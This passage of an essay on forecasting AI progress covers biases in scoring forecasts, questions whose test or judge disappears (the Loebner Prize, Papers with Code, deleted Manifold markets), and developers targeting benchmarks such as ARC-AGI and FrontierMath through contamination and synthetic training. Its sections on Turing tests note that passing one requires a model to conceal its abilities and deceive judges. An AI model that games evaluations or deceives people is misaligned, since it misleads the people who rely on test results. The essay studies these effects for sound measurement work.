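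| 2035 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Someone who scored the forecasters in 2027 would find that ten out of ten milestones had arrived after being given only a 50 percent chance, and would conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI. Adding questions with short deadlines reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If another 100 accurate 50 percent forecasts all came due in 2026, the total by the end of 2027 would be 60 yeses out of 110, or 55 percent.

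*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus. Only 1.7 percent of the events in its sample had deadlines after the researchers collected the data, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Choosing questions by their original deadlines corrects for this. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against sorting questions by how long the events took, because even a perfect forecaster will then look too slow on early events and too fast on late ones.

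The bias affects some of the evidence above more than the rest. The Millennium question is an extreme case, since any panel question with a 2040 deadline that has already resolved probably did so because AI moved fast. The tournament's Olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so it would still be open if AI had failed in 2025. Without that question, the average probability for the remaining three tests rises to only 12 percent for superforecasters and 30 percent for experts, so their forecasts still look too slow. The survey about 2025 avoids the bias because every question had the same deadline, and its benchmark forecasts were much more balanced.

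Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is based partly on forecasts for dates still to come. This probably introduces little bias for forecasts about December 2026, because a forecast that was much too fast would also have looked doubtful by October. The bias is a bigger problem for forecasts about 2030.

The same mistake can distort a person's own timeline. Suppose Jonas has ten independent signposts, and he originally gave each a 60 percent chance of happening within three years if timelines are short and a 20 percent chance if they are long. After a year, two have just happened and eight have not. If he counts only the two that happened, his probability of short timelines will rise from 50 percent to more than 90. If he also counts the eight that have not happened in the first year, it should rise only to 63 percent.

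## Questions that lose their test, source or judge

Jonas can conclude that a signpost hasn't happened only while somebody is still checking for it. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI can stay open until 2200, but few contests, websites or research institutes will last that long. One of the question's four conditions refers to a contest that had stopped using judges four months before the question opened.

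### The Loebner Prize

The American businessman Hugh Loebner set up a yearly contest, first held in 1991, for programs that imitate people in conversation. Each year's best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Loebner also offered silver and gold medals, which nobody ever won. According to a report in the International Herald Tribune (2001), the silver medal came with $25,000 and was for a program that could fool half the judges in typed conversation. The gold medal came with $100,000 and was for a program that could also look and sound like a person.

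*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay from May 2023, reconstructs the rules from old web pages. The finals had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge exchanged messages with one program and one person for 25 minutes. Each judge met every program, and a program had to fool two of the four judges to win silver. No program fooled any judge at the 2011 contest, according to *Loebner Prize*, a page from the University of Exeter, which hosted it.

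The essay points out that even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by chance. If the four judges can only guess, there is a 69 percent chance that at least two will guess wrong, which is enough for silver. A poor program with a one-in-five chance of fooling each judge would still win silver 18 percent of the time.

Loebner died in 2016, and the prize last used judges and hidden human competitors in 2018. In 2019 AISB, the society that ran the contest, made it part of a public event in Swansea with 17 chatbots. AISB (2019) reported over 300 visitors. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, knew they were talking to programs, so the contest no longer tested whether a program could pass as human. BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported that year that the prize no longer had any funding, and by November 2020 BBC's *Robot Bores* was calling it defunct.

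Ten months later, a new Metaculus question opened, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 and only a 0.5 percent chance of a date after 2100, although the literal answer was probably "never". Metaculus closed the question as ambiguous in March 2025, though "annulled" would have fitted the site's own definitions better because the prize no longer existed.

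Far more people forecast on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, where 791 forecasters put the chance of a yes at 60 percent. By December 2024 it had closed to forecasts and was waiting for a resolution. With no contest to award the medal, somebody has to decide whether another test is similar enough. The lack of a contest also affects Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), on the interval between that test and AGI. It should resolve in 2075, but nobody can calculate the interval without knowing when the test was passed.

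### Four conditions for one AI system

The question on weakly general AI requires a single system to meet four conditions. One involves a Winograd test, which checks whether the system can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too big." Another involves the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and a third involves *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores 24 rooms full of traps.

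| Condition | Evidence that AI can do it | Obstacle to a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for Loebner's silver medal | In a 2025 study, people took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. | The conversations lasted five minutes, not 25. |
| Score at least 90 percent on a Winograd test | Language models have been good at such sentences for years. | The same system must also meet the other conditions. |
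| Beat three-quarters of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Two AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. | The system may have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't check. |
| Explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | AI had finished a Pokémon game by August 2026. | No qualifying attempt by a general system seems to be on record. |

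In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, judged that the Atari game was the only condition still unmet, according to Blockchain News. That seems generous about the Turing test, which the 2023 essay described as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. A commenter on Manifold took the 2025 study as strong evidence that AI could pass a full test, or would very soon. The study may well show that, but it doesn't meet the condition.

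The Turing test also requires a system to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize five times, gives the example of a program asked for the population of Norway, which would have to say something like "no idea" because an exact answer would give it away. Companies have little reason to train a model to do this, and some reason not to. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* argues that the big labs are trying to stop their models from deceiving people, so a question that relies on a test of deception will resolve a year or two late.

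A condition that nobody has tested can therefore keep the whole question open even after AI can meet every condition. Suppose AI can already do all four things, and each year there is a 30 percent chance that somebody gives a suitable system a proper Turing test and, independently, a 30 percent chance that somebody tries the Atari game on the same system. If companies replace their models so often that both trials must happen in the same year, the question has a 9 percent chance of resolving yes each year. The average wait is about eleven years.

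A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" for this kind of reason, citing the Atari game and the requirement for one unified system. The trader could make that bet without thinking AI was weak. Similarly, Jonas should not lower his probability of short timelines each month that nobody runs the tests, since a month without tests is equally likely whether timelines are short or long.

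### A median that kept moving away

In early 2020 the forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2050. According to The Decoder, their median then moved to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. Since late 2024 it has mostly moved to later dates.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months |
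| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | 14 months |

The first median comes from Anthony's question page. The June 2026 median comes from Metaculus, where forecasters still gave a one-in-four chance of a date after March 2032. Over those eighteen months, the median date for weakly general AI moved eighteen months later, so it was still two years away.

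Some of this drift is normal, because each month without the event rules out the earliest dates. But Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026, a period that overlaps with most of the drift. If the question depended only on what AI can do, that progress should have brought the median date closer. The forecasters had probably begun to doubt that anyone would run the tests. Some may also have thought in 2024 that a Loebner-type test would be easier than it is.

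Anyone using this question as a signpost should therefore be cautious when the median moves in either direction. A later median may mean that forecasters have lost confidence in the test, and the sudden drop in July 2026 could reflect either progress in AI or a more lenient reading of the rules.

### Closed institutes, frozen tables and deleted accounts

A question can also depend on an institution that has closed. One of the conditional-tree questions that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2024 relies on the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that had closed that April. After a merger, an institution's name may survive but refer to something else. Traders on Manifold were betting on whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would sell shares to the public in 2026. After xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX, the question's creator said that a SpaceX share sale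 would count, and one took place in June. That sale is much weaker evidence that investors want to own AI companies than a sale of shares in xAI alone would have been.

A question can also depend on a government policy that is later withdrawn. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Its 31 forecasters put the chance of a yes at 90 percent, but Metaculus annulled the question. It may have done so because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the threshold in January 2025.

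When a leaderboard shuts, many questions can lose their source at once. Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published results in AI, closed in July 2025. According to Coursera, it had 1,500 leaderboards, and its data remain public. Codesota, a company that hopes to replace the site, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that the old address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who resolves a 2026 question from the preserved data will find the records as they stood in mid-2025 and may conclude that progress stopped.

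A benchmark can still be available after models become too good for it to measure. The best models have reached the top of METR's time-horizon scale, so the current test could not resolve a question with a threshold of 100 hours, however much the models improved.

Losing a question's author can be just as serious. On Manifold, one user created more than twenty markets on whether AGI would arrive before particular years, up to 2048, and then deleted their account. The description was a few sentences long and required AGI to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". A trader called dreev proposed settling all of them by another market's Turing test. Others replied that the Turing test has nothing to do with AGI, or wanted to define AGI as an AI that can do any remote worker's job. Some argued for resolving the markets as N/A, while others objected that this would take back profits traders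 had already made.

Changing the criteria would have moved money between traders without any news about AI. dreev admitted to betting heavily on "no" while asking for stricter criteria. Another trader noticed people already betting on which substitute would win, and suggested leaving the decision to moderators with no stake in these markets. The criteria of the proposed Turing-test market were still a draft. In November 2025, traders on Manifold were still debating what the first of the remaining markets meant, with less than two months left on it.

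### Why annulments distort the record

Organisers have good reason to drop a test once machines can pass it, because everyone scores near the top and another round reveals little. If they drop it before a question based on it resolves, a question that would probably have resolved yes is annulled instead. Tests that AI still fails remain useful, so organisers keep running them and the questions based on them resolve no.

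Suppose forecasters give AI a 50 percent chance of passing each of 100 tests by a deadline, and are exactly right. Before anyone records an official result, organisers drop 40 percent of the tests that AI can pass. They also drop 10 percent of the others, for lack of money or interest.

| | Tests AI can pass | Tests AI can't pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Annulled | 20 | 5 | 25 |
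| Resolved | 30 yes | 45 no | 75 |

Only 30 of the 75 resolved questions, or 40 percent, end in a yes, so a reader would conclude that the forecasters had expected too much of AI. The early-resolution bias described earlier creates the opposite error by making forecasters look too pessimistic about AI, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

This also affects forecasts. Forecasters who want a good score should say 40 percent rather than 50, because nobody will score the annulled questions. That 40 percent is the chance of a yes if the question survives. To get the chance that AI will have the ability, a reader must multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6, the ratio of the two survival rates, which turns 40 percent back into 50.

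An annulment can be evidence about timelines. Jonas gave his signpost a 60 percent chance if timelines are short and 20 percent if they are long. With these rates of dropping tests, the chance of an annulment is 28 percent if timelines are short (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%) and 16 percent if they are long (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). The likelihood ratio is 1.75, so an annulment should raise his probability of short timelines from 50 percent to about 64. If he learns why the question was annulled, he should update on that reason instead. He would stay at 50 percent if the sponsor had died. If the test was dropped because every leading model now gets full marks, he would be justified in moving to the 75 percent he had planned for a yes.

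Nobody seems to have measured how strong this bias is on real platforms, and some losses don't fit the pattern. The Loebner Prize lost its funding while winning programs still typically scored only about 30 out of 100 for resemblance to a human. Papers with Code took its easy and hard benchmarks down together. The annulled question about the American government does fit, since forecasters had expected a yes. Anyone scoring a set of forecasts can at least count the annulled questions and check their last probabilities.

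### How well the remedies work

Archiving is the easiest precaution. McCaslin and colleagues put a link to a saved copy beside every web address in their report. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) preserves the questions that organisers used to choose the finalists, along with each program's answers and scores. It shows, for example, that a program called Aidan scored zero for replying "really, tell me more" when asked whether it consented to having the conversation recorded.

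Anyone could give those questions to a new model today. The 2023 essay guessed that a suitably trained GPT-4 would already answer them in a way indistinguishable from a person. But they were only the qualifying round, a fixed list with no follow-ups, and the published answers may since have ended up in training data. The finals depended on live judges, so nobody can repeat them exactly. The rules are also incomplete, since the essay says it was unclear how much the judges knew about the people they were chatting with.

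An old exam is easier to preserve. The College Board replaced the paper SAT with a shorter digital one in 2024, but the weakly general AI question specifies paper exams from about 2015 to 2020, which still exist.

Describing what a test does, instead of naming it, protects a question better than an archive does. The silver-medal question required an award from the Loebner Prize itself, so no other contest could settle it. The weakly general AI question accepts a Turing test "of the type" that would win the medal, so anyone can still organise one. Rosenberg and colleagues accepted a finding from ARC Evals "or a similar group", so their question still worked after ARC Evals became METR. A Metaculus question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test names no contest. In October 2025 its 175 forecasters gave a median of May 2029. Such wording keeps a question usable if a contest or organisation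 changes, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will run the test.

A successor with the same name can be worse than none. In 2019, visitors in Swansea were still choosing the winner of a "Loebner Prize", but the contest had no hidden human competitors, so the result had no bearing on the silver medal. The same caution applies to Papers with Code, which Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has been reviving with AI agents that read papers and build the leaderboards. In June 2026, Rogge was checking the results personally. The revived tables may be more complete than the old ones, but a score could rise just because an agent found a paper that the original site had missed. Before switching, a question writer should check that the old and new sources agree for a period that both cover.

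Someone still has to decide whether a substitute is close enough. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, Metaculus's question on a stronger form of general AI accepts any sufficiently similar Turing test that the site's administrators consider well designed. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, tied to the Kurzweil and Kapor bet, allows an equivalent test if the betting site no longer exists, and then resolution by moderator consensus or as N/A. These clauses would have prevented much of the argument among traders in the AGI markets. They work best if the substitute judge holds no position in the market and has already ruled on a few sample cases.

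Shorter deadlines reduce the risk. A source with a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year has an 81 percent chance of lasting two years, but only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten and a 4 percent chance of lasting thirty. Someone interested in 2040 can ask a new two-year question every January and replace any source that has disappeared. This approach doesn't produce a single forecast for 2040, and short questions can still fail, as did the one about the American government, which ran for less than two years.

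Forecasters could also pay to keep a test going. The 2011 Loebner contest at the University of Exeter had $5,750 in prizes. About 1,700 people have forecast on the weakly general AI question, so less than $4 from each would cover the same prizes for a year, although judges and organisers would cost extra.

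## Announced challenges as targets for developers

A prize can keep a test running, but it also gives developers a reason to work on that test in particular. They may then pass it without making the wider progress that the organisers hoped to detect.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a surprise exam shows what pupils have learned, but if they have drilled on past papers for months, their scores partly reflect the drilling.

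### How effort changes the likelihood ratio

Strathern's wording is too strong for signposts, because reaching a targeted milestone can still be evidence. Suppose Jonas thinks it equally likely that AI is making broad progress at most kinds of mental work and that it is improving only at the tasks its developers concentrate on. He gives a milestone a 90 percent chance of being reached in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second. Then somebody offers a prize for reaching it, and focused effort raises the second figure to 60 percent.

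| | Nobody targets the milestone | Developers target it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with broad progress | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success without it | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 9 | 1.5 |
| Jonas's belief in broad progress after a success | 90% | 60% |
| His belief after a failure | 10% | 20% |

The effort makes success much weaker evidence, but failure still lowers his belief from 50 percent to 20 percent. Announced challenges are therefore more useful for identifying what AI can't yet do than for interpreting a success.

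Jonas may not know whether developers will target the milestone. If he gives that a 50 percent chance under either hypothesis, the chance of success without broad progress averages 35 percent, and a success has a ratio of about 2.6. He could also write down both ratios and choose between them later, but developers seldom reveal everything they trained a model on.

### ARC-AGI and its prize

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 so that nobody could prepare for it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Most people can solve the puzzles without training, but the language model GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and its successor GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024.

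That year Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with over $1 million in prizes. By the end of it, ARC Prize (2024), which runs the competition, knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. Several large companies had started internal projects.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they had helped.

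ARC Prize replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but had harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A player who finishes a level in ten times as many moves as a typical person scores 1 percent on that level.

The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with earlier reports, including the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

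| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, as released | 3% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best leading model | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

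In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. OpenAI turned on these two settings in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 did surprisingly badly, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they made a large difference. Chollet accepted such settings because OpenAI had not developed them for this test and any customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

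Whether a signpost of 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 had been met would thus depend on the setup, which few people would have thought to specify in March. The adapted setup meets the threshold, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score with the standard setup is 81.2 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### What its makers said before and after

ARC Prize did not present a high score on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. After o3's success, it called the model a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but said it still failed some very easy puzzles. It predicted that o3 might score under 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which proved correct. It proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

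ARC Prize was more willing to treat a low score as proof that AGI had not arrived. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented the new games as a measure of the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore and learn in unfamiliar situations. In April 2026, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* published the results of 458 human players and commented, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

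Five months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it could finish a game. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

The two positions are compatible, though holding both may look like moving the goalposts. Suppose an AGI would have a 99 percent chance of a high score, and a system short of AGI would have a 50 percent chance. The likelihood ratio for AGI is then 0.02 after a low score and about 2 after a high one. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the system was an AGI would lower that to about half a percent after a low score and raise it to 33 percent after a high one. But the averaging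 check rules out treating a low score as evidence against AGI and a high score as no evidence. ARC Prize had not said beforehand how far a high score should change anyone's mind.

The makers' broader predictions have held up less well. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By December, according to Faisal, the organisers were citing the AI-assisted proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as products of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

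### How much of the rise came from targeting

One way to detect targeting is to compare a model's scores on public and hidden problems. The o3 preview scored 82.8 percent on the public puzzles and 75.7 percent on the hidden ones, or 91.5 and 87.5 percent with more computing. Those gaps are too small to explain a rise from 5 percent. But The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the startup Poetiq found much larger drops for many other models. ARC Prize (2026) notes that an entrant in the 2026 contest found that success on the public games did not reliably predict success on the hidden ones.

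A small gap doesn't rule out targeting, because developers can train on millions of imitations of the hidden puzzles without seeing any of them. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model invents new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. It repeats this until its training covers most of what the hidden set could contain.

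Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. ARC-AGI stores each colour as a number, and when they tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, though nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC-AGI. The model had evidently absorbed a lot of ARC-AGI data, but the researchers could not measure how much this raised its score.

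Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24 percent for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the puzzles came from the hidden part of the test. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the score, but a system built to win this contest may be useless for anything else. If Jonas had used "AI scores 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2" as a signpost for broad progress, he should have considered it fairly likely to be met even without such progress.

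The time AI takes to pass each new version may be more informative than any score. AI took about five years to pass 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at most fifteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3, using the adapted setup. Developers can start working on a test as soon as they see it, but they can't practice for years on an unpublished format. Some of the acceleration could still come from greater effort, since far more companies were following the tests in 2026 than in 2019.

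### Why a targeted success still counts

When developers train a system for an announced challenge, its success is weaker evidence that it can do other tasks, but it still shows that the system can do that one. Someone whose long timeline rests on the belief that AI can never learn the rules of an unfamiliar game has to give up that belief after such a success, whatever OpenAI trained the system on.

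Developers' ability to hit announced targets also matters in itself. Chollet and colleagues argue that developers can now reliably automate a kind of task if the model knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers. Developers still have to pay to gather the knowledge and build the checks. If they can do that for a puzzle contest in months, they may be able to do it for one occupation after another, and AI could transform the economy without ever generalising as people do. Anyone who expects this should care less about whether developers targeted a milestone than about how much it cost to reach.

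A concentrated effort by developers can also be evidence of investment. Suppose the chance of such an effort is 80 percent if AI is progressing broadly, because investors are enthusiastic, and 40 percent if it isn't. Using the chances of success from Jonas's table, the probability of effort followed by success is 72 percent in the first case (80% × 90%) and 24 percent in the second (40% × 60%). The ratio is 3, twice what Jonas would get from the success alone. But if a large prize would attract the same effort in either case, the ratio falls back to 1.5.

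Some targeted skills transfer to other problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how researchers designed software around a model to help it play three of the games, then tried that software on games they had not seen. With software from a Duke University team, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one new game but stayed at 0 in another. The paper concludes that such software does not carry over to unseen games, but its own example suggests that it sometimes does and that nobody can predict when. The paper also notes that asking models to reason step by step began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's reasoning models.

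### Private tests and who can see them

Keeping problems hidden stops developers from memorising the answers, the simplest form of targeting. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden games, and its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. Training on imitations of the public problems should therefore help less than it did with the first two versions. ARC Prize has also appointed outside academics to audit its testing.

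The strongest protection, keeping the games off outside servers, doesn't work for the most advanced models, because they run only on their developers' servers. ARC Prize tests these models on 55 "semi-private" games and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55 for contest entries, which it can run itself.

A developer may have access to a test that is hidden from the public, as happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. OpenAI paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with 2 percent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold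 some solutions as a check.

When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement. But anyone using FrontierMath as a signpost should ask for the score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI never had. Conflicts of interest like this are hard to avoid, because hard tests need funding and the companies with the most money are also the ones being tested.

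### Fresh problems, general systems and real work

New problems, such as those in each year's Olympiad, remove the risk of leaked answers without requiring anyone to keep a secret for long. But developers can still practise the style, and the problems may resemble ones that models can already solve, as Epoch AI found with the 2025 Olympiad. A question writer who wants new problems should therefore also specify how they must differ from the old ones.

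Another defence is to require one general system to succeed, which excludes programs like the specialised provers Christiano worried about at the Olympiad. ARC Prize tries to do this on its official leaderboard by accepting only general-purpose models and giving them all the same short instructions. However, a company can train a general model on a million practice puzzles, and the organisers can't inspect that training. The requirement works best if the same model must also do well on unrelated tests.

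Targeting does less harm when the test closely resembles the work that matters. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

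A developer who trains a model to do many kinds of freelance projects has built a model that can do much freelance work, which is itself an effect on the economy. The score could still mislead if developers learned how to impress the graders rather than serve a client. The score also covers separate projects that end in a finished product, so it is weaker evidence about jobs that mainly involve dealing with people.

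### Many signposts at once

Developers can't give every milestone special attention. Suppose Jonas lists 20 milestones, each with a 90 percent chance of being met if progress is broad and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. He would expect 18 successes with broad progress and two without it. If progress isn't broad but developers target three of the milestones and raise their chances to 60 percent, he should still expect only 3.5 successes (17 × 10% + 3 × 60%).

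This defence fails if all 20 milestones appear in one well-known index, because a company can then target the whole index. If each milestone had a 60 percent chance of success, Jonas would expect 12 successes without broad progress. If the milestones also shared a cause, as AI milestones often do, 18 successes would not be surprising. He could instead announce a pool of several hundred tasks and draw the 20 by lottery at the deadline. To prepare, developers would have to improve on most of the tasks in the pool, which is close to the broad progress he wants to detect.

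### Secret signposts with a public commitment

A person can also keep a signpost secret until it resolves, so nobody can target it. Readers then need proof that the person didn't write or change it afterwards. A cryptographic hash, published in advance, provides this proof. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and the same text always produces the same code. With the standard function SHA-256, the code has 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so even a one-letter change is obvious.

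Suppose Marta worries that robot makers will train their machines to cook the three dishes on her list. She can publish the rest of her signpost and commit to the list as follows.

1. She writes the names of the dishes in a file and adds a long string of random characters.
2. She calculates the hash of the whole file.
3. She publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that she can't edit later, and keeps an exact copy of the file.
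4. Shortly before the test, she gives the list to the magazine that will run it.
5. After the test, she publishes the file. Anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the one she published.

The random characters prevent guessing. If Marta had chosen her dishes from a list of 1,000 well-known ones, a computer could hash all of the roughly 166 million possible combinations in minutes and find the match. With 40 random characters in the file, that search is infeasible. No publicly known method can recover the text from a SHA-256 hash or find a second text with the same hash. For a signpost that will stay sealed for ten years, she could publish hashes from two different functions in case somebody breaks one of them.

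A hash proves only that the text existed by a certain date. Marta could publish one hash for "the robot will succeed" and another for "the robot will fail", then reveal whichever turned out to be right. To prevent this, she should state how many sealed files she has and promise to open all of them by a fixed date. If she leaves any file unopened, readers should count it against her.

Sealing a question also prevents others from pointing out ambiguities, betting on it or building conditional forecasts around it, and its author may be tempted to interpret vague wording generously once it is unsealed. Marta avoids most of these problems by sealing only the dishes. Critics can examine her deadline, criteria and update rule in advance, and robot makers who want to pass her test still have to build a machine that can cook many different meals.
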